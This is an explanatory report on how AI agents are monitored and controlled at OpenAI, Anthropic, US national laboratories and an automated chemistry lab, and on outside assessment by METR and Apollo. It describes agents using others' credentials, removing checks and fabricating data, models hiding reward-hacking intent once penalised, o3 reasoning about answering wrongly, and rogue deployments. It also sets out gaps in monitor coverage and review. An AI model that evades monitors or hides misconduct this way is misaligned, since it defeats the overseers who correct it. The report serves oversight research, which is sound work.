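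OpenAI also changed what its agents could access. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was tightening sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems, and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did so. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, added that OpenAI had written clearer rules for when staff should escalate a concern. Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before wider internal release. Lehane is OpenAI's head of global affairs and was arguing for legislation, so his essay lists the company's measures but does not assess them.

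OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, lists monitoring as one of four protections, along with training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, and blocking certain actions. The importance of each depends on the stage of a model's life. During training, the most capable models have no live internet access. They work in sandboxes with restricted permissions and inside virtual machines (simulated computers that share physical hardware), with further barriers at the network's edge. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

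A model isolated this strictly would be nearly useless to staff. During internal deployment, OpenAI's staff can give a model access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the November post, says that OpenAI relies more at this stage on the model's alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring. The monitoring is meant especially to detect agents that bypass security restrictions or send sensitive data to unauthorised destinations. A monitoring failure is probably more serious in internal deployment than in training, since fewer barriers would remain.

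An alert is useful only if someone can act on it. OpenAI has built a system called Control Room that stops further model output from a research workload within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own off switch. In 35 seconds, an agent could take 35 more steps if its model responds in one second, or one more step if each response takes 30 seconds. The 35-second delay is short compared with the minutes or hours that may pass before anyone gives the instruction.

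OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) explains that the company also uses the monitors' flags to track signs of misalignment from one training step to the next during reinforcement learning. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, this helps the company decide whether to continue, modify or halt a run. A rising rate of flags would be a reason to investigate, although harder tasks or a more sensitive monitor could also cause an increase.

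The December post also covers fixed tests and adversarial audits, in which AI agents try to provoke misconduct in the model. In these audits, models used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were in the way, and made up substitute data without telling the user. The audits can't show how often this happens in ordinary work. Monitoring real use is better suited to measuring that, and it also turns up mistakes that a test designer might not think of. For example, one agent at OpenAI misread a user's instruction about messages as also covering security notifications, and disabled an alert.

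OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will assess the company's safeguards and monitoring from inside, so outsiders may soon be able to say more about how it monitors agents.

### Anthropic's review after the fact

Google DeepMind's June 2026 plan for controlling its own agents proposes measuring monitoring by its coverage, ability to detect misconduct, and response time. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which describes the company's monitoring as of 15 July, can be compared with OpenAI's account on these points. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic because OpenAI's account is three months newer and followed a major expansion.

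According to Diario TI, Anthropic's automated system reviews transcripts of internal use after the fact. OpenAI's monitoring also runs separately, so the agent doesn't wait for approval, but it is meant to raise an alert within minutes. Reviewing finished transcripts can uncover a problem and help prevent the next one, but it usually happens too late to interrupt the session where the problem occurred.

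Anthropic reports that most high-risk internal use takes place on monitored systems, but it gives no percentage. It reviews a random 0.2% of transcripts from some of the remaining traffic. At that rate, a problem would have to occur in about 1,500 transcripts for the sample to have a 95% chance of including one, compared with 59 at OpenAI's rate of 5%. OpenAI's sample is a second check on traffic that the probes have already screened, while Anthropic's is the main review for the traffic it covers.

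This thinly sampled traffic included the cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems. Such light review can make sense for work in which nobody expects harm, but these evaluations were some of the company's riskiest work. In October, Anthropic said it had cut off live internet access in all of its internal evaluations.

The monitors are also weaker models than the agents they watch. A weaker model costs less to run, and a developer may have more reason to trust it, since an older and less capable model is less likely to help an agent deceive people. However, it may not understand what a more capable agent is doing. In March, OpenAI instead relied mainly on its most powerful models as monitors and ran older ones on the same sessions as an additional check. But a model with aims of its own might not report a copy of itself.

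In OpenAI's tests on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors based on its sibling models Terra and Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that this was partly because it had optimised the monitoring instructions for Sol. Developers therefore have a reason to test several monitors on their own cases, but the tests don't show whether a stronger monitor is worth the risk that it shares the agent's faults.

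METR's October review of the risk report found that human review at Anthropic ran days behind and that some areas had reduced coverage. Unlike Anthropic's 0.2% figure, this is an outside finding, although METR based it on the company's internal report. METR also concluded that the risk was low mostly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the safeguards. If that is right, the same monitoring would give less protection as models become more capable.

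### Why developers don't train models against their monitors

OpenAI chooses not to lower a model's reward when a monitor flags misconduct during training, because it found in earlier experiments that a model can learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping it.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) examined reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward by exploiting a flaw in its task, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. It reported that models often stated such plans in their chain of thought, sometimes with the words "Let's hack", and that another language model could flag them. When the researchers penalised these thoughts, most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models hid their intent.

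To see why this can happen, suppose an honest attempt at a hard task earns an average reward of 0.4, a successful hack earns 1.0, and the developer subtracts 0.8 whenever the monitor flags the reasoning.

| What the model does | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Hacks the task and writes that it is doing so | 1.0 | 0.2 |
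| Hacks the task, and its reasoning doesn't reveal it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The penalty makes the open hack score lower than honest work, as the developer intended. But the hidden hack now scores highest, so reinforcement learning makes it more likely each time it occurs, even if the model didn't plan to hide the hack.

Removing the flagged samples from training would create a similar problem, because the only hacks left for the model to learn from would be those the monitor had missed. OpenAI therefore keeps training samples that trigger a misalignment monitor and leaves their reward unchanged. The monitors run asynchronously, so training doesn't have to wait for investigations. Anthropic likewise reports that it doesn't train its models against the monitor that searches its training data for reward hacking.

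An uncomfortable consequence of the policy is that the model is still rewarded for misconduct the developer has noticed. The developer can repair the flawed task so that the hack no longer earns a reward, which removes the incentive without penalising honest reasoning about the hack. Halting or modifying a run because of the monitors' flags puts some pressure on what models reveal, since runs with fewer flags are more likely to continue. That pressure should be far weaker than a penalty on every sample, because a developer makes only a handful of such decisions in a run, while the training software adjusts the model many thousands of times.

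## How are AI systems supervised in classified and automated laboratories?

OpenAI can monitor its own agents closely because it runs the models, the computers and the monitors. When it supplies a model to a laboratory with a classified network, the model runs on someone else's computers, possibly without the same monitoring.

### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

The three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) that it would put a reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that researchers from all three laboratories share. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that Venado had moved to a classified network and was running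 OpenAI's o3. The planned work included research on how plutonium ages.

The model therefore runs on the laboratory's own processors and serves researchers at three named laboratories. A later OpenAI post, *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026), still describes Venado as a shared resource but doesn't name the model, so a newer model may have replaced o3. None of the three announcements covers what Venado logs, who reads the logs, or whether the model can use tools.

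OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from researchers with security clearances. But someone can review a use case without reading the sessions, so a reviewer might approve a project on plutonium and never learn what the model told the people working on it.

If the site keeps only the model's answers, it may miss problems that appear in the model's reasoning. In a test that Kirgis and colleagues cite, o3's reasoning included a remark that it should answer some questions wrongly. The test doesn't show that o3 gives wrong answers at Los Alamos.

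The Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up research with AI, will probably make agents more common in these laboratories. OpenAI has committed $4 million of access to Codex, its coding agent, for about 2,000 researchers at national laboratories and universities. The department's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team* describes a platform for "multi-agent workflows on open and classified systems". For classified work, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment, set up with Amazon Web Services, that will host its first Genesis work.

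The department has published 26 research challenges for the programme. One of them asks for agents that write safety analyses and run large simulations on their own, using data systems with "end-to-end audit logs", according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). The challenge describes future systems, so it is not evidence of what the department's laboratories record today.

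### What classified systems record about their users

US departments that handle classified information must run programmes to detect insider threats. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) traces this duty to an executive order by President Obama and has a chapter on monitoring what people do on networks. A 2014 directive, CNSSD 504, sets the technical requirements and defines user activity monitoring as the ability to observe and record what an individual does, at any time, on any device that accesses government information.

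The National Insider Threat Task Force's *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM* lists five capabilities that every department should have. Some apply to AI agents better than others. The right-hand column below applies the directive's terms to agents and isn't official guidance.

| Required capability | What it captures when a person works | What it may miss when an agent works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keystroke monitoring | Everything the person types | Everything the agent does after it gets its instructions |
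| Full application content | Emails, chats, imports and exports | Tool calls on a server, if only the chat program is monitored |
| Screen capture | What the person's screen shows | Work that never appears on a screen |
| File shadowing | A document's movements, even under a new name | The link between a document and a summary that a model wrote from it |
| Attribution to a specific user | Whose activity it was | Whether the user or the agent chose the action |

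These requirements suit a chat system fairly well. Slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describe the lab's Terrier tool, which searches and summarises weapons data and answers questions about it. If the monitoring software captures the full content of the chat, an investigator can see both the question and the answer under the name of the person who asked.

These monitoring tools are much less suited to an agent on a distant server. The Toronto agent kept submitting wells during hours when it received no messages, so a keystroke log from those hours would have contained no instructions to it. NIST's control on insider threats, which STIG Viewer reproduces, calls for monitoring of "individual employee activities" on classified government computers. Software on an employee's workstation can record that she started an agent, but the agent's later actions may happen entirely on a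 supercomputer.

Unlike an AI developer's reviewers, the analysts who receive these records look for employees who may be leaking secrets or planning harm. They may have no reason to look at the session of an agent that invents a missing value in a simulation, because the agent hasn't leaked anything. Announcements from the NNSA laboratories don't make clear how the laboratories divide this work for AI models.

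### Who can review use on a disconnected network

Sites isolate networks from the outside to keep their data in. Sandia had a similar aim for sensitive unclassified work when it developed its own chat system in 2024. According to AFCEA's *Sandia National Laboratories Develops Generative AI Platform*, the questions and answers don't go to Microsoft or OpenAI. As a result, those companies can't notice if a model starts to behave oddly.

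A site on a fully disconnected network has to do the monitoring that the AI developer would otherwise do. It needs computing power to run the monitors, and reviewers who have clearances and understand language models. It also has to bring in every update. If the developer discovers that its monitors miss a certain kind of deception, the site stays exposed to it until someone brings the improved version through the site's approval process.

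The developer can't learn from failures it never hears about, and after a serious incident it may be unable to examine the transcript that would explain what happened.

A developer can still help supervise its model on a classified network. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a deployment in a classified cloud where OpenAI runs the safety software and updates the classifiers, the programs that check how people use the model. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances take part. The company argues that this lets it verify for itself that nobody crosses its "red lines", which prohibit mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

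That is a company's defence of a disputed contract, and it doesn't specify how much of the traffic the classifiers scan or what the researchers may see. The red lines also concern what officials use the model for, so an agent that deleted the wrong data during a permitted task would not cross any of them. Still, the arrangement gives OpenAI a way to monitor how the model is used, and no announcement about Venado describes one in comparable detail.

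Other companies' arrangements may differ. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reports that eight companies have agreements to put AI on the Defense Department's secret and more restricted networks. OpenAI asked the department to offer its terms to every AI company, but the article doesn't establish whether the others control their own safety software. Claude was already on classified networks inside a product by Palantir, a data-analysis company, according to Breaking Defense (2026). When one company's model runs inside another's product on a government network, each of the three parties may hold only part of the record.

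Training models on classified data would make outside review even harder. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the department plans to allow this in accredited data centres, and company staff would see the data only rarely and with clearance. A model trained this way might repeat secrets in its answers, so even a transcript of a routine test could be classified.

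The weapons laboratories have also trained a model together. Each keeps its own data, and they exchange the model's weights under an agreement described in Sandia Lab News (2025). Because the laboratories are the developer, they don't lose monitoring by an outside company, but they have to build all the monitoring themselves.

Isolating a network also protects only the systems on it. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the weapons systems remain on closed networks, while AI training systems and data staging areas often operate in less restricted environments. A site that reviewed only the closed network would miss what agents did in those environments.

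### From a proposed measurement to a result

Some laboratories that use AI to run experiments publish their supervision in detail. The Toronto system is a good one to follow because Liu and colleagues describe each check between the agent and the instrument:

1. The agent proposes the reactions, and chemists review the design. People prepare the plate and register each well in the database. The software refuses to run an unregistered well.
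2. The agent drafts the limits of the campaign. Software checks that the instrument can run the proposed method, and a panel then shows the researcher the wells, the objective, the method and the number of injections. The researcher approves or denies the whole plan, and uses a separate switch to let the agent act.
3. The agent picks a well and asks for a measurement. Software on the laboratory server checks the request against the emergency stop, the switch, the approved limits and the method.
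4. The database service confirms that the sample exists and creates a measurement entry marked "submitted".
5. Software on the instrument's control PC reserves the instrument, checks the method against its own approved list, and adds the run to a queue of at most 20.
6. The instrument injects 0.2 microlitres of the sample and records the light it absorbs and the masses of its ions. The control PC uploads the raw file.
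7. A background program finds the file, updates the ledger and starts a new agent turn. The agent interprets the result, records it and chooses another well.

A person decides in steps 1 and 2, and software decides after that. The researcher can turn off the switch or use the emergency stop, but neither interrupts an injection that the instrument has already started. This limitation hardly matters for a seven-minute measurement but would be serious for an overheating reaction.

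All 12 refusals in the exported log came in the first 52 minutes. Eight prevented duplicates: three repeated calls, three wells already in the queue, and two attempts to create a campaign that already existed. Of the other four requests, two conflicted with another session, one was made when the queue was full, and one was made before the researcher had enabled the agent's execution. The agent never submitted an unapproved method. The checks evidently catch ordinary mistakes, but the campaign barely tested them against requests that could do damage.

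The checks also don't cover chemical hazards, so an approved plan containing a dangerous mixture could pass all of them. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a chemical-safety agent to assess the hazards before anyone approves the limits. *PEN-STACK* (2026), a set of software tools for designing changes to genomes, has a comparable check for biosecurity. It screens a design before submission to a remote laboratory and, if it flags the design, returns a refusal without a protocol. So far the tool issues only mock or dry-run receipts, so it shows where such a check belongs but doesn't provide evidence of how well one works.

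### What the instrument's records can settle

An auditor trying to reconstruct the measurement of well E4, the best one on the Toronto plate, could answer some questions with much more certainty than others.

| Question | Best available record | How far it settles the matter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When did the measurement run? | The instrument's queue and raw file | Almost completely, if the clock is right |
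| How much sample did the instrument inject? | The method it ran | The volume it was set to inject |
| Did the sample reach the detector? | The signal from a reference substance in every well | Well |
| Which oxidant was in the well, and how much? | The registered plate layout | Only what people meant to put there |
| Why did the agent choose this well next? | The agent's reasoning, if someone kept it | Partly; the instrument's records don't help |

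Before the measurements, people added the same amount of a reference substance, acetanilide, to every well. If its signal is missing from a measurement, the sample probably never arrived, so the absence of dye is uninformative. The agent flagged wells B2 and C4 as possible failed transfers because both lacked this signal. A command log alone would have listed them as ordinary injections.

The oxidants are a weaker point because people measured them out by hand. For potassium permanganate, the strongest oxidant, the agent's analysis gave the following amounts of dye relative to E4, with doses expressed as multiples of the amount of starting material.

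| Dose | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dye, as % of E4 | 30.2 | 77.6 | 27.0 | 100 |

The drop at the third dose might be a real chemical effect, or someone might have pipetted the wrong volume. The instrument's own software also found 27.0%, so the measurement is probably sound, but it can't show whether the right volume went into the well. Neither can the acetanilide, which people added after the reaction. Each dose had only one well, so there is no second sample to compare. A robot's log would at least have contained the volume it was told to dispense, and a balance under the plate could have confirmed that this amount was dispensed.

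*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, also concludes that a failure goes undetected in any automated laboratory, however autonomous, if no instrument measures it.

An agent's reasons for its choices can be lost even when all of its actions are recorded. The instrument's records show that the agent measured well E2 twice during the campaign, but not why it repeated the measurement. In the Toronto system, clearing the chat also resets the agent's reasoning log, while the ledger and the database keep the actions. An auditor might therefore have a complete list of measurements but no explanation for their order.

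### Rules for electronic laboratory records

The main US rule on drug companies' electronic records is 21 CFR Part 11, a 1997 Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation. It applies to electronic records that other FDA rules require, such as those from drug manufacturing and safety studies, so it would not normally cover an academic dye experiment.

Part 11 requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail that records the time when operators create, change or delete a record. Changes must not hide earlier values. The company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record itself and let the FDA inspect it. In 2003 guidance, the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail clause, but companies still had to follow the underlying documentation rules.

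The change to the injection limit in Toronto bypassed the approval step, but an audit trail that met Part 11 would still have preserved the old limit and the time of the change.

The rule's assumptions about who acts are clearest in its requirements for signatures. The company must verify a person's identity before assigning them an electronic signature, which only that person may use. A signed record must show the signer's name, the time, and what the signature means, such as approval or authorship. An AI agent can create a record under this system, but it can't sign one because it isn't an individual who can take responsibility.

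Part 11 doesn't require a log to distinguish an entry that a chemist typed from one that an agent made through her account, or to record a model's version, instructions or reasoning. Another FDA regulation, Part 58, requires slightly more for safety studies in the laboratory. Anyone who changes an automated data entry must give a reason and identify the responsible individual. An agent that made the change could supply a reason, but a company would still have to name a person, who might never have seen the entry.

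Le Cong, a Stanford professor who co-founded the laboratory-AI project LabOS, told the trade magazine GEN that it is still unclear how companies should preserve and report AI involvement in submissions to regulators. He thinks existing regulation and quality control protect fairly well against physical harm, because people still have to carry out many of the steps. That protection will weaken as laboratories automate those steps.

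### Approving each step or approving limits

The strongest reason to have a person approve every step is that physical actions can be hard to undo. A person who sees a command before it runs may recognise a problem that no limit covers. Step-by-step approval also lets an auditor see who approved each command and when, which a single approval at the start does not.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, cites a 2025 study in which models that answered questions about a field well weren't reliably competent at laboratory work. An agent's knowledgeable explanation is therefore not proof that its next command is right. The review also concludes that experiments so far show agents completing parts of the research cycle with particular equipment, but don't establish that an agent can run a laboratory unattended.

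Approving every step is slow, however. If a researcher had spent 30 seconds on each of the 465 tool calls in Toronto, the approvals would have taken nearly four hours, and many tool calls only read or analyse data. Approving only the 20 injections would have been quick, but someone would have had to be available overnight, or the instrument would have stood idle until morning.

Limits approved in advance avoid the wait for a human decision, and software applies them the same way at any hour. They are suitable when the researcher can foresee what might go wrong and a poor choice wastes little sample or time. In Toronto, a poor choice of well used 0.2 microlitres of sample and perhaps 15 minutes of instrument time.

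The limit on injections also affects how the agent searches. Liu and colleagues reran the agent on a simulated instrument that returned the stored measurements. With tight limits, it usually measured the best well at around its seventh injection. When it had enough injections for all 28 wells, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well at its 21st. The researchers ran the 28-well case only once, so the difference may not replicate, but a person who approves a generous limit as a precaution may be unknowingly choosing a slower search.

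As a compromise, Cong would let agents carry out routine work but instruct them to get human approval for any action not explicitly stated in the protocol. This instruction depends on the agent recognising when an action is outside the protocol, so it is safer if software enforces the same boundary, as the Toronto checks do for wells and methods.

For measurements like those in Toronto, approving the limits once seems sufficient. The case for one-time approval is much weaker when making new substances, because the first mistake could hurt someone. Liu and colleagues plan to let the agent choose which reaction to prepare next, while an operator or approved automation prepares it. A chemist should approve each new reaction before the operator or automation mixes it, until software can assess the chemistry as reliably as it now checks the queue.

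## Who reads the records, and how much can they check?

A rule that a chemist must approve each new reaction protects a laboratory only if she reads the requests carefully. The laboratory can instead review the agent's actions afterwards. In simulations, UK AISI found this much cheaper than holding each action for review, but less protective.

### How often approvers catch a dangerous request

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users for approval by default before it ran commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code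 auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention.

To measure this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding sessions in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the commands to a classifier, a program that checks each tool call before it runs. The company published the totals and the numbers of disagreements, and the other two numbers in the table can be calculated from these by subtraction.

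| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone.

Anthropic used this study to justify a change to its own product, and the testers were not risking their own code. A chemist whose samples are at stake would probably read the requests more carefully. The trend within sessions may be more relevant to laboratories than the average. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A person who had to approve all 465 tool calls in Toronto would have reached 50 about a tenth of the way through.

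Sixty-two percent of users have at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. An auditor therefore needs to know whether "approved" in a log means that a person read the command, that a rule set earlier allowed it, or that a classifier let it through.

People review plans more closely. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented. Some of those rejections were surely about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people had read the plans. This supports approving limits once, as the researcher did in Toronto.

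Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. The experiment doesn't contradict this advice, because someone who gets one such request a week is in a different position from someone who gets 50 in an afternoon.

### Automation bias and attention

A person who reviews an agent's work often starts with another program's assessment of it. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests even when other evidence contradicts it.

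Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms each. Every image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system, and the researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy dropped less among the most experienced, from 82% to 46%.

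People also rely on software to notice things for them. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students watched gauges in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually, but not always, reliable. When the aid failed to report an event, these students responded to it only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. Staff at a facility that installs a monitor may likewise stop looking at sessions it doesn't flag. To counter this, the facility could have reviewers write down their own judgement before they read the monitor's output.

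Attention also declines when nothing happens. In Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people spent two hours watching a pointer move in small steps around a blank dial and had to respond when it occasionally made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than 25% in each later half hour.

People miss rare targets more often than common ones, even when they haven't been watching for long. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Reading a transcript differs from searching a picture, so these percentages may not carry over. But serious misconduct by agents is probably much rarer than one session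 in a hundred.

### Nine real cases and a thousand false alarms

Consider a facility with 1,000,000 agent sessions, 10 of which contain serious misconduct. Its monitor catches 90% of serious cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other sessions. It produces

0.9 × 10 = 9 true alarms

0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

The probability that a flagged session is serious is then 9 / 1,009, or about 0.9%. It is this low, even though the monitor is quite accurate by ordinary standards, because harmless sessions outnumber serious ones by about 100,000 to 1.

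If a person needs ten minutes to review each flag, all 1,009 take about 168 hours. That is roughly one full-time job if the flags come from a month of sessions. If the facility runs a million sessions a day, it needs 21 people reviewing flags for full eight-hour shifts, and more to cover holidays.

Making the monitor more sensitive wouldn't help with staffing. A monitor that caught every serious case would add one true alarm and still raise the thousand false ones. Raising the threshold for a flag would reduce the reading, but would probably also miss some of the nine real cases.

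Reviewers will also make mistakes. If they missed 30% of the serious cases, as people did with rare tools in Wolfe's experiment, they would recognise only 6.3 of the nine on average.

A second stage of review can reduce both problems. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement at AI companies, in which monitors flag transcripts and people judge the flagged activity. Some companies, including OpenAI, put an investigating agent between the monitors and the human reviewers. If that agent passes on 90% of the real cases and 2% of the false alarms, reviewers receive 8.1 real cases and 20 false alarms. Spending an hour on each file would take them only about 28 hours.

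About 29% of the files would now be serious. In Wolfe's experiment, people missed 16% of the tools when a tenth of the pictures contained one and 7% when half did, so 12% is a fair guess for the miss rate here. The reviewers would recognise about 7.1 cases. The investigator discards almost one real case, but the facility would still find more of them because its staff would miss fewer of those they read.

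The 2% is optimistic if the investigator and the monitor make the same mistakes. If one language model flags a harmless session, another may well flag it too, so the investigator might pass on far more than 20 false alarms. The facility can measure this by adding known cases to the queue, as airport security does when its software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images. Reviewers would also see realistic targets more often, which may keep them alert.

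According to METR, as reported by The Indian Express, review of individual actions can fail in four ways: the action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, the monitor may never receive it, the monitor may miss it, or a human reviewer may wrongly clear it. A facility that reports only how often its monitor catches test cases has measured only the third kind of failure.

The same newspaper reports that OpenAI is reviewing 50 petabytes of data on its agents' recent conduct, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. If one millionth of that were text worth reading, it would be about 8 billion words, which would take one person about 280 years to read at 250 words a minute and 2,000 hours a year. OpenAI uses AI to sift through the data, so people will see only a small selection.

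### METR's proposal for outside assessment

The staff who review flags work for the developer whose agents they are checking. Outside assessors are not employees, but until recently they mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests come too late for risks that arise during internal use and don't check the developer's own procedures, including whether its monitors cover every deployment. It wants "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the developer with about the same access as employees.

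Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and more editorial independence than in earlier assessments. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, meaning agents that run without their developer's permission or oversight, but couldn't make them very robust.

On 14 October 2026, METR proposed a fuller assessment in which assessors would survey the misbehaviour already in a developer's records, then test whether those records understate the risk. The survey alone gives only a minimum count of misbehaviour. METR had documented 44 incidents by August, according to The Decoder, but such a count depends on how hard people looked as well as how often agents misbehaved.

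Reviewers can test for an undercount by planting cases in the records. If a search finds 12 real cases and 60% of the planted ones, the true number is probably nearer 12 / 0.6 = 20. This assumes that real cases are as easy to find as planted ones. If an agent tried to conceal what it did, 20 is too low.

METR asks for transcripts and access to the models. An assessor who receives only flagged transcripts can't find what the monitors missed. With access to the model, she can rerun a session with altered evidence, as Anthropic did when it investigated Mythos 5. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR also wants private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

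Companies and METR rely on claims about how reliable their assessments are. Redwood Research argues that neither capability tests nor auditing games (exercises in which investigators look for a flaw deliberately put into a model) strongly support those claims. This is a problem for the second part of METR's proposal, because an assessor who finds no sign of an undercount also has to show that her methods would have found one.

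In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that someone could confirm or refute, she argues, and the field has no settled methods for measuring it. She wants the evidence itself to be public so that standards can develop.

### Testing the monitor instead of reading everything

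Six METR employees now work with Anthropic's internal systems. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic has roughly 30,000 research and engineering agents, or about 5,000 for each of the six to follow.

A random sample doesn't solve this. If assessors read 3,000 sessions and found nothing serious, a million sessions could still contain almost 1,000 serious cases. Assessors can learn more by testing whether the monitor would find rare cases than by spending the same time looking for them themselves.

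In Apollo Research's embedded evaluations, the developer makes specific claims, which assessors try to confirm or refute. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) warns that these evaluations may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if the developer ignores their findings. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, November 2026) applies the approach to monitoring and proposes six claims, beginning with coverage, capability and trust.

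Coverage is the share of activity that a monitor reviews. The coverage claim is that monitors run everywhere the developer uses its models internally, and one counterexample refutes it. The claim would have been false for OpenAI in July, when it had no misalignment monitors on its internal cybersecurity evaluations. To look for counterexamples, an assessor needs a full list of where the developer's models run, which she could check against computing bills or network records.

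The capability claim is that the monitors would detect a rogue deployment. Assessors can test this by staging attempts and counting how many the monitors catch. A monitor that misses 3% of attempts still has about a 5% chance of catching 100 in a row (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). After 100 successes, assessors can rule out a miss rate much above 3%, but only for attempts similar to the staged ones.

The claim that the monitors are themselves trustworthy is probably the hardest to test. A monitor that shares the faults of the agent it watches might do well on staged attempts but behave differently in a real case.

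These claims build on four others about the models. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) requires developers to be able to say that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests suggest the model has no tendency towards it, that no model attempted it during internal use, and that reasoning about it would be detectable. A developer can't support the claim that no model attempted subversion unless its monitors would have noticed an attempt, so monitoring matters even to developers that trust their models.

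The monitoring post leaves out sandboxes and blocking by design, so a developer could satisfy its claims and still be unable to stop an agent in time.

### Secrets, security and independence

Developers have two main reasons to limit what assessors can see and publish. The details that explain a risk may also be trade secrets, such as how the company trains its models, and each additional person with access could leak information. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says companies worry that assessors could take proprietary information to rivals.

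The pilot review, from 21 July to 11 August, dealt with this through strict physical and legal controls. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices it issued never left the building. The assessors gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the assessors couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. They haven't verified OpenAI's fixes for the weaknesses they found.

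These controls convincingly address concerns about leaks. They are less satisfactory for the public, which can't tell whether details were left out of a short summary because they are secret or because they are embarrassing.

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but its newer agreement with METR gives it less control over publication. According to Reuters, Anthropic can't veto findings about risks, incidents or its own practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly question them without revealing what they cover. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Other assessors get weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

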